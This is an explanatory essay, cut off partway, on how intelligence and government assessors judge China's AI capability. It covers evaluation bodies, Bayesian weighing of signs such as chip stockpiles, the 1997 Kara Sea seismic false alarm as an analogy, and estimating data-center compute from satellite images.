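# How intelligence assessments misread signs of AI capability

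## What an AI capability assessment is and what can go wrong

An AI capability assessment is an estimate of how advanced another country's artificial intelligence is. These assessments influence what governments spend, which technology they let their companies export, how tightly they regulate their own developers and, in a crisis, how they interpret the other side's moves. In most of the public work, American and British institutions assess China.

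Analysts can rarely examine a rival's best system directly. They work from chip purchases, new data centers, test scores, company announcements, military parades and sometimes a conspicuous lack of news. Much of this evidence would look about the same whether or not an exceptional system existed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described China's progress toward the most advanced models as one of the biggest unknowns in AI security, a week after a Chinese company had put one of its best models online for anyone to download.

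### Four questions in one

"How advanced is China's AI?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four, and they can have different answers.

The narrowest question is about capability itself, meaning what the rival's best system can do when given a hard problem. A tester with access to the model can answer it by experiment.

How widely a country uses AI is separate from how capable its models are. A country can use middling models widely, or build the world's best model and use it in only a few offices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, examined both performance and adoption when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that they trailed American models on both measures, but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. A reader who hears only about the low adoption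 or only about the rapid growth will get the wrong picture.

An assessment also has to judge whether the rival's armed forces have adopted the technology. A model that tops a coding leaderboard does not help an army until the army has installed it on secure networks, supplied it with military data and taught officers when to trust it. This work can lag years behind the best civilian model. An army can also get quite far with an older model, since many military tasks, such as sorting images or drafting reports, do not need the best one.

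And what does the rival intend? Governments publish plans and targets, so evidence on this is plentiful, but it is evidence about wishes.

Assessments go wrong when people treat evidence on one of these questions as an answer to another. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, argues that this happens constantly in the American debate. Tests over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the overall situation. On talent, for example, the stories of well-known researchers who left the United States to lead work at Chinese companies are vivid, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions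 in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

Qian criticizes the view that competition with China rules out slowing AI development, while other observers are more alarmed by that competition. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between the US and China "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The warning about swapped questions holds whoever is right about the gap.

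### The basic terms

Suppose a satellite photographs a large new building with an electrical substation beside it and rows of cooling units on the roof. The photograph is a capability signal, meaning any observation that an analyst treats as evidence of what a rival's AI can do. The combination of heavy power supply and cooling is a signature, the observable pattern that an activity leaves, in this case running a data center. From the power supply, the analyst may estimate how many chips the building holds. That chip count is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a capability nobody can measure directly.

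The chips provide compute, the processing power that developers use to build or run AI. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a standard chip from the American company Nvidia. In training, a computer builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model for its users. The building in the photograph could be used to train a record-breaking system or to answer customers' questions with an ordinary one.

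Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through their own service. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and test these open-weight models. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which helps foreign analysts because they can test the models themselves.

An assessment can conclude that an advanced capability exists when it does not (a false positive) or miss one that does exist (a false negative). The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a false positive, in which many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in missiles. The closest recent case of a false negative is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised investors in January 2025. Efforts to reduce one error tend to increase the other. An agency that demands stronger proof before issuing a warning will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real developments.

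Either error can attach to any of the four questions, so an analyst can be right about the model and wrong about the army.

### Who makes the assessments

The broadest official judgment comes from the US intelligence agencies, which send Congress a public report on threats to the country every year. About a page of the March 2026 report covers AI (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). The agencies wrote that "China is the most capable competitor in the AI space" and that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". They also wrote that China is "driving AI adoption at scale", at home and abroad, using a large talent pool, extensive datasets, government money and foreign partnerships.

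The agencies gave readers very little to go on in 2026. They ranked China as the "most capable competitor" but didn't say how far behind it was, and that phrase fits a country three months behind as well as one three years behind. They described the direction of China's AI use and gave a date for its aim, but the AI chapter has nothing on how far China's armed forces have put AI into service. The agencies had gone a little further in 2025. According to Dawn, they judged then that the Chinese military likely planned to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks, though this was also a judgment about plans. They also attached the words "almost certainly" to their 2025 claim about China's strategy for 2030, but stated the aim without that qualifier in 2026.

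The agencies offered talent and data as reasons why China can spread AI quickly. Readers could easily take these as evidence that China's best models are about to overtake America's, an inference Qian disputes. Qian argues, for example, that Chinese and American labs do their initial training largely on the same, mostly Western internet, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and the big Chinese platforms block outsiders' software from collecting their content.

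Government testers answer a narrower question in far more detail. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce, and its mandate covers the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how its testers work. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran the model on servers it controlled rather than through the company's service. It chose the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer its users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that no mistake in its own setup was lowering the model's results. Finally, it compared GLM-5.2 with other models on a range of tasks, some of which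 it keeps private, and concluded that the model was about as capable as an American one released six months earlier.

For three of the strongest American models in that comparison, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. American testers can hardly count on a Chinese company that keeps its weights private to provide such versions. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, much of this work would quickly become harder.

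The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing for the British government. In July 2026, it and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. Outside government, the best-known assessor using public information is probably Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales and data centers and combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These groups tell the public a good deal about what models can do and something about how widely people use them. They can say much less about intentions and military use, where the agencies' secret sources should be most useful.

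Intelligence agencies may soon have a larger role. On 4 October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays press reports that the intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, and that the task force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, which would mean early February 2027. The task force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so its brief sounds mostly domestic.

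A presidential order of 29 September instructed executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, so the phrase in a later American document about China may mean either such a system or AI in general.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

In the same report of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community estimated that more than 3,000 missiles threaten the American homeland now and that more than 16,000 will by 2035. The agencies gave no such estimate for AI, and it is hard to see what they would count.

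Other countries can watch a missile program because workers build the missile in a factory, crews move it to a launcher, and engineers have to fly it to know that it works. A finished AI model is harder to watch because it is a file. Any army could download a model, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2, and leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Training a new model from scratch leaves traces because it takes many chips and a lot of power, but copying, adapting and using one may leave almost none.

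Hardware also reveals little about whether an AI project is civilian or military. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on the kind of Nvidia chips that commercial data centers buy, and a weapons laboratory would want the same ones. In their chapter on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the agencies write that dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, make it harder to detect new programs or follow their progress. The problem seems greater with AI, because a nuclear program eventually needs material and equipment that have few innocent uses, while a developer can build a language model for an army with the same equipment it would use to build one for a bank.

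Assessments can also go wrong because of unreleased models. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in the spring, it compared the most capable publicly released models of the two countries. A developer may hold back a stronger model for further testing, its own research or a government customer, so a test of released models establishes only a rival's minimum capability. This invites false negatives, in which analysts miss a stronger hidden model. It also invites false positives, in which they suspect one that doesn't exist, because no test of released models can rule it out. According to Qian, a lasting effect of the DeepSeek shock is that people accept that China is behind on the tests but then ask whether it has some secret advantage that the tests miss.

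Finally, unlike a missile count, a ranking can become outdated because of what competitors do. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, The Korea Times reported. American companies had released better models in the meantime, so an official still relying on the July ranking would have overestimated Moonshot AI's position.

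### What outsiders can know in late 2026

The newest overall comparison shows China well behind. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 47. Ahmed put the capability lag at up to nine months. This lag is the time between a leading model's release and a rival model reaching the same measured level.

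A nine-month lag is within the usual range. Using data to about the start of 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Estimates of the lag on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks are somewhat lower. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. NDTV reported this estimate under the headline *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, which doesn't mention cybersecurity. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

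That October, the financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence said Chinese models trailed US models by only 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The figure came from a single test, LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. Depending on whether officials read only this report or only Ahmed, they would conclude that China had nearly caught up or was falling further behind. The lag in months is probably the better guide, because two models can score within a few points of each other on one test and still differ greatly in what they can do. The best Chinese models that outsiders can test seem to be roughly six to nine months behind.

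The agencies keep secret anything they believe beyond their published page. The National Intelligence Council, which prepared the March 2026 assessment, offers policymakers more in a classified setting, but outsiders cannot check whether the classified estimates are too high or too low. The public evidence on how such judgments go wrong comes from official tests, open sources such as satellite images and chip sales, and older episodes whose files governments have declassified. Researchers can use those files to compare what analysts believed with what the rival actually had. Most of the files concern bombers, missiles and weapons programs, so they are a better guide to analysts' habits than to the behavior of AI.

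## Why a single sign rarely proves an advanced system

Suppose a rival country has bought far more AI chips than its known companies seem to need. It may be running a secret project to build a system ahead of anything on the market. Jason Ross Arnold gives a more mundane explanation in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025): the government is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or it may expect tighter American export controls and want a reserve. An analyst who sees only the stockpile can't tell which explanation is right.

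### How far a stockpile should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, tells an analyst how far to shift toward the secret project. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. The base rate is how probable the capability was before the new evidence arrived, and it determines the starting odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the capability exists than if it does not.

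In an example with invented numbers, an analyst starts with a base rate of 5% for a secret frontier project. She thinks a country with such a project would stockpile chips 80% of the time, and a country without one would do so 40% of the time, to run a cloud service or hedge against export controls. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2. Seeing a stockpile therefore raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a probability of about 9.5%.

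Counting cases makes the result less surprising. Out of 1,000 imaginary countries, 50 have a secret project and 40 of those stockpile. The other 950 have no project, but 380 of them stockpile too. In total, 420 countries stockpile, and 40 of them have a secret project.

A chip stockpile fits a secret project very well, but an analyst who checks only that will overlook how often countries without a project also hoard chips. Even if every secret project involved a stockpile, the probability of a project would rise only to about 12%. If only 4% of countries without a project hoarded chips, the likelihood ratio would be 20 and the probability about 51%. So the analyst usually learns more by finding out how often governments hoard chips for ordinary reasons than by studying how a secret project would behave.

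### When two signs share a cause

Now the rival's best-known AI researchers stop publishing. The analyst believes this happens in 60% of countries with a secret project and 20% of countries without one, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying again gives odds of 6 to 19, so two weak signs seem to have raised a remote possibility to 24%.

That multiplication is valid only if the second ratio holds among countries that have already stockpiled chips, and it may not. A government that fears export controls has reason both to hoard chips and to tell its researchers to keep quiet, since their papers might reveal which chips they use and how they got them. So researchers may be quiet in more than 20% of stockpiling countries that have no secret project. If the figure is 40%, the second sign has a ratio of only 1.5, which makes the odds 3 to 19 and the probability about 14%.

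The analyst who arrived at 24% double-counted the fear of export controls by treating the full warehouses and the researchers' silence as independent signs, although that fear caused both. In the extreme case, the second sign adds no information. If two newspapers report the same leaked invoice, for example, the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the first is counted.

An innocent explanation for one sign can also make the next sign stronger evidence of an advanced system. If the only innocent explanation for the chips were a national cloud service, the government would probably want to advertise it, so silence would have a likelihood ratio above 3. An analyst therefore has to ask how likely the next sign would be under each innocent explanation.

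### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

A probability of 14% does not tell a government what to do. That also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the capability exists, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A government that acts risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. A government that waits risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

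p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which a government acts on a warning. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 10%. At that threshold, the government in the example would hold off after seeing the chips, at 9.5%, and act once the researchers went quiet, at 14%. Acting at 14% would be rational even though about six in seven warnings at that level would be wrong.

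The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If acting prevented only half, M would halve and the threshold would rise to about 18%. Each action also has its own threshold. Ordering more satellite photographs does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a government can do it even when the probability is very low. The threshold for sabotage should be far higher because a mistaken attack could start a war.

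Estimates of M can easily become extreme. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers criticizes a proposal that rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Arnold writes that missing a rival's breakthrough could mean permanent domination by that rival. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and almost any rumor will meet it. But Arnold also describes false alarms that end in retaliation and escalation, which would make F enormous too. An official who counts only the danger of a miss will set the threshold too low.

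A government that acts on a 14% probability may know that its rival probably has no secret system and take precautions anyway. Another may take the same measures because it is convinced that the system exists. Only the second has made a false positive, in the sense of drawing a wrong conclusion. If new evidence lowers the probability below the first government's threshold for acting, that government should cut back, while the second is likely to explain the evidence away. The two may be hard to tell apart in public, because a minister asking for money has little reason to mention that the threat probably does not exist.

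### How seismologists tell tests from earthquakes

Analysts who monitor nuclear tests face the same problem of look-alikes, but they can often check their answers. Many things besides an underground nuclear explosion shake the ground. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Research Council, 2012) reports that there are more than 600 documented earthquakes a day and that mines set off several million tons of chemical explosives a year.

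Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along the top. The fastest body waves, P waves, push and pull rock along their direction of travel, while the slower S waves shear it sideways. An explosion pushes outward on the rock around it, which makes strong P waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which makes strong S waves and surface waves. So when a distant explosion and a shallow earthquake have body waves of the same size, the earthquake normally has larger surface waves. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares two events in Nevada, a nuclear explosion of magnitude 5.6 and an earthquake of magnitude 5.7. At a station in California, the earthquake's surface wave was about ten times as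 large.

The prototype of the international data center for the test ban compared an event's surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with its body-wave magnitude (mb) using the line Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.20. For an event with a body-wave magnitude of 5, the line is at 4.05, and a surface-wave magnitude well above that points to an earthquake. In *Study of Regional Surface Waves and Frequency-dependent Ms:mb Discrimination*, Kremenetskaya, Asming and colleagues tried the comparison on old recordings, made at a station in northwestern Russia, of 11 confirmed nuclear explosions and 17 presumed earthquakes. The two groups separated well, but one earthquake off the Norwegian coast fell among the explosions.

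The method is weakest for small seismic events, whose surface waves are lost in the background noise. Small events are also more common. According to the National Research Council, about 21 events a day worldwide exceed magnitude 4, and about 210 exceed magnitude 3. Detecting signals a tenth as strong therefore means ruling out about ten times as many innocent events, so as instruments become more sensitive, a smaller share of the events they detect are the ones being sought.

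The surface-wave comparison still leaves many events that need other methods to identify. Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025) note in *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* that it screens out only about 40% of events as earthquakes, and that some shallow earthquakes look very much like explosions.

### The Kara Sea tremor of August 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers in northern Europe and Russia detected a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed the test ban treaty less than a year earlier. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that American analysts were already watching the islands. Satellites had photographed equipment going into the ground, with cables running from the holes to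 nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier tests.

It also looked almost exactly like something legal. Russia said it was carrying out experiments at the site in which ordinary explosives compress nuclear material without starting a chain reaction, and the United States was running similar ones in Nevada. Van der Vink, Park and colleagues point out in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (1998) that the preparations for such an experiment are nearly identical to those for a real test. In the terms of the chip example, the photographs had a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Then the ground shook at the right time and apparently in the right place, and analysts took the coincidence as confirmation.

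The tremor did not come from the test site. Seismologists find the distance to a tremor from the delay between its P waves and its slower S waves, which grows by about one second for every 8 kilometers. A Finnish station that the United States used to monitor the test site happened to be almost exactly as far from the tremor as from the site, so it recorded the same delay as for the 1990 nuclear test. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, found that the delay at Kevo, another Finnish station, was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test, which ruled out the test site.

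American officials had better information than this from the beginning. About an hour after the tremor, the prototype data center in Virginia automatically placed it at sea, more than 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya. Two days later, a committee of government specialists chaired by the CIA threw out the readings from the Russian and Swedish stations because it considered their sensors poorly calibrated. From the remaining data, it judged that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. But by Smith's account, the alert that went to policymakers placed the event at the test site without qualification and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test. One recipient said it conveyed "very high confidence".

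On 20 August the United States formally protested to Moscow. Asking Russia for an explanation could have been sensible even if the accusation had only a 10% chance of being true, since asking does little harm. But the officials who protested thought the probability was far higher. They were mistaken because of discarded data and a clerical error, on top of an ambiguous photograph. The protest did only modest harm in 1997, but it might have done more in an earlier decade. Sykes (2000) reports in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* that a senior Russian monitoring scientist thought the same accusation at the height of the Cold War would have seriously raised tensions.

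The government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). The CIA's own statement, *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), accepted that the tremor was in the Kara Sea, was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity on the islands. It did not say whether the event was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion.

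Many seismologists thought this was too cautious. The surface-wave comparison was little help because the tremor was too weak for distant stations to detect. Hartse (1997), in *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, instead used the ratio of P waves to S waves at closer stations, and the tremor fell clearly among the earthquakes. A small aftershock about four hours later also suggested an earthquake, since aftershocks are common after earthquakes and, according to Richards and Kim, a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would not produce a detectable one.

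The scientists who knew the region best dissented. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999), in *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*, had no doubt that the tremor was at sea, at least 100 kilometers from the test site, but they questioned the reliability of the wave ratio. In recordings of a single nuclear explosion, the ratio varied about tenfold between sensors spread over 100 kilometers. Larger explosions also seemed to have higher ratios than small ones, which made it risky to compare a magnitude 3.5 tremor with a magnitude 5.6 test. They concluded that the source of the tremor "remains unresolved". Later work has given the ratio more support, at least elsewhere. Walter, Dodge and colleagues, in *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*, found that at higher frequencies it separates North Korea's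 six declared tests very effectively from natural earthquakes in the region.

The location was the main reason the accusation failed. The water there is about 400 meters deep, and Richards and Kim argue that a nuclear test under it would have needed a vast drilling operation. The CIA looked for signs of drilling, unusual radioactivity and underwater blast sounds, and found none.

Past experience could also have made the analysts more careful. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) lists five small events on or near Novaya Zemlya since 1986. Defense Department officials at first called four of them suspicious or ambiguous, but in Sykes's view detailed study showed that all five were earthquakes. Two happened on 31 December and 13 January. None of the Soviet Union's 42 underground tests on the islands took place between early December and early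 May, when the site is frozen and dark much of the time. An analyst who knew this should have assumed that a winter test was very unlikely before looking at any seismogram.

A newer dispute concerns a signal too small for these methods. In February 2026, a US assistant secretary of state, Christopher Yeaw, said that a magnitude 2.75 tremor in June 2020 had been a Chinese nuclear test at Lop Nor, in western China. He said it was consistent with neither an earthquake nor a mining blast, according to 444's *Kína föld alatti nukleáris robbantást hajtott végre hat évvel ezelőtt* (2026). China denied the accusation. The organization that runs the worldwide monitoring network confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart but said it could not determine their cause from that data alone. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that another American official said China had muffled the blast to hide it.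 Muffling is physically possible, but the claim makes the accusation harder to test, because a faint signal no longer counts against it.

### What AI analysts cannot check

Physics ties a seismic signature to its source. Rock responds to a blast in the same way whichever country set it off, and a recording from 1990 still helps seismologists judge one from 1997. But Selby (2015) writes in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* that the physical basis of the surface-wave comparison is "still not fully understood", and that North Korea's first three declared tests had larger surface waves than other explosions of similar body-wave size. So the rule depends heavily on the long list of events whose cause is known.

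No law connects the number of chips a country has to what its models can do, and the connection shifts as developers find better methods. Analysts may be able to use satellite images to estimate a data center's power use fairly well, but not to determine its purpose. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which needed considerably less money and infrastructure than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. An analyst who judged it by the chips earlier models had needed would have underestimated it. Analysts could also overestimate a country that has many chips but uses them badly.

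The lack of a record of confirmed cases is probably the greater handicap. Replacing the invented 40% in the chip example with a real figure would require a list of national chip stockpiles and what each was for, which governments rarely publish. Analysts do get some confirmation when a developer releases a model, because testers such as CAISI can then measure it and compare the result with earlier guesses. But a project that stays secret never enters the record, and neither does a suspicion about a project that never existed. Anyone with a few seismograms could disprove the Kara Sea accusation by showing that the tremor was in the wrong place, but a false rumor about a hidden Chinese model can't be checked that way.

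### Working with a guessed base rate

The obvious objection to this arithmetic is that the base rate is a guess, since nobody has observed many countries close to building an unprecedented AI system and counted how many succeeded. An analyst could say 1% or 20% with equal confidence, and the precise-looking answer might impress people who would have questioned a hunch.

Allison and Herzog (2025) face a similar difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, which studies whether AI will help countries build nuclear weapons undetected faster than it helps others catch them. They accept that nobody can attach firm probabilities to this. They give the ability to detect a starting score of 50 and the ability to hide a starting score of 20, then run scenarios ranging from one in which AI progress levels off to one in which it grows almost exponentially. They write that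 their purpose is "to impose analytical discipline" rather than to predict.

The same approach works for the chip stockpile. With the invented ratios from above, three different base rates give these results:

| Base rate | After the chips | After both signs, with a shared cause | After both signs, counted as separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 14% | 24% |
| 20% | 33% | 43% | 60% |

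With the same 10% threshold, an official who starts at 1% should not act on any of this evidence, even after counting the shared cause twice. An official who starts at 20% was over the threshold before seeing any of it. Arguing about warehouses would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about the base rate. The two signs affect the decision only for an official who starts near 5%.

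The table also shows what kind of evidence would be worth collecting. To bring the first official up to the threshold, a new sign would need a likelihood ratio of about 11, if it were the only evidence. To bring the second official down to the threshold, the sign would have to be less than half as likely with a secret project as without one. Evidence about who is using the chips might move either official that far, but more photographs of chip warehouses will not.

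Writing down a range for the base rate answers part of the objection. It exposes double counting and makes it harder for an official to quietly pick a rate because it gives the desired result. But the range could still be wrong. The true rate for a secret frontier project could be well below 1%, and AI analysts do not have the past cases that seismologists would use to settle such a question.

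## Chips, data centers and electricity as evidence

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, runs a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, last updated on 6 November 2026, the site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI estimated these figures from satellite images, company statements and Huawei's chip sales, making an assumption at each step. Concluding that Huawei is training an advanced model at Horinger requires several more assumptions, which the images support much less well.

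### From rooftop fans to megawatts

An analyst must first establish that a building is a data center, because a large data center looks much like a warehouse from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests checking the building's edges, where trucks and loading areas point to a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together identify an AI data center: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation.

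Ordinary cloud data centers have these too, but need less cooling for their size because their chips give off less heat. At Horinger, builders cleared land for three zones in October 2023, but only two later got the dense cooling that AI chips need. Epoch AI doesn't count the third.

Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because they also use a lot of power around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The largest reach 500 MW, about three times the power supply for computing at Horinger, but most mining machines can do only one kind of calculation, so they can't train a model. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, so the risk of mistaking a mine for an AI data center is greater elsewhere.

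The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling limits how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat each can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then it calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

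IT power is the power the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

The true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could compare the model's results with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These checks probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, since Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data.

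Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that produced a believable number would be harder to catch. Analysts could also underestimate a building's capacity, because Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

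### Finished, half-equipped or idle

Cooling equipment shows how many chips a hall could support, but the hall may still be empty. Epoch AI therefore looks for signs that the equipment is running. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the image. Water vapor may also be visible above working cooling towers.

In March 2026, Building 4 at the Horinger site had cooling towers but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI left the building out and kept its estimate for the site at 19,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who counted the building based on its towers would have estimated about 41,000. By August two more buildings were running, and Epoch AI's estimate reached 81,000.

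Even spinning fans at a data center do not show how many of its racks contain chips. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of racks do, based on the reported occupancy rate for the wider Horinger New Area, but the rate at this site could be well above or below that. In *Tech war*, Che (2024) reported warnings that China was building too many AI data centers while usage remained low, so half-empty halls are a realistic possibility.

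Company announcements can be worse evidence than satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists tracked construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel seems to have been still nearing completion in August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its target from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for an initial phase.

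The same study used cooling equipment to estimate the total power of Colossus, a data center in Memphis built by the American company xAI. The estimate was 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a giant site from a medium one, but too wide to track small changes. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this is more a demonstration of the method than an independent test.

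### From megawatts to chips

Once analysts have a power estimate, they can calculate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

Analysts need to know which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner has bought, allowing about three months between sale and use. That inference is relatively safe for Huawei's Horinger data center because Huawei makes the chips itself. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI estimates the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C's rated computing speed is 76% of an Nvidia H100's.

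The guess about chip type would matter more at a site with an unknown owner. Xataka cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. Changing one assumption at a time gives these rough results for Horinger:

| Assumption | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 81,000 |
| Power estimate wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 to 113,000 |
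| Power estimate wrong by a factor of 2 | 40,000 to 162,000 |
| Racks half full instead of 76% full | 53,000 |
| Racks completely full | 107,000 |
| Nvidia's newest chips instead of Huawei's | 200,000 |

The power estimate seems unlikely to be off by a factor of two here. Epoch AI found that the cooling on four buildings, one of them not yet running, could support 286 MW. The substation has a capacity of 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, both reasonably close to the cooling figure. But none of these figures shows how many racks are full.

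Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's compute at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison is much more reliable than the figure of 81,000, because Horinger would still be at only 14% if it had twice the estimated compute, and below 20% even with Nvidia's newest chips. But the comparison includes only one of Huawei's sites. Huawei's campus at Wuhu is expected to reach about 151,000 H100-equivalents in December 2027.

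### From chips to a trained model

A chip's rated speed is an upper limit, and programmers may achieve much less. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and poorly documented. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, rates the 910C slightly worse for training than Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. The 910C's rated speed is about five times the H20's. If ChinaTalk is right, Horinger provides fewer than 17,000 H100-equivalents for training. ChinaTalk's assessment may be too harsh, but the disagreement over usable compute is larger than any likely error in the power estimate.

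The size of a training run also depends on how long it lasts:

training compute = rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time

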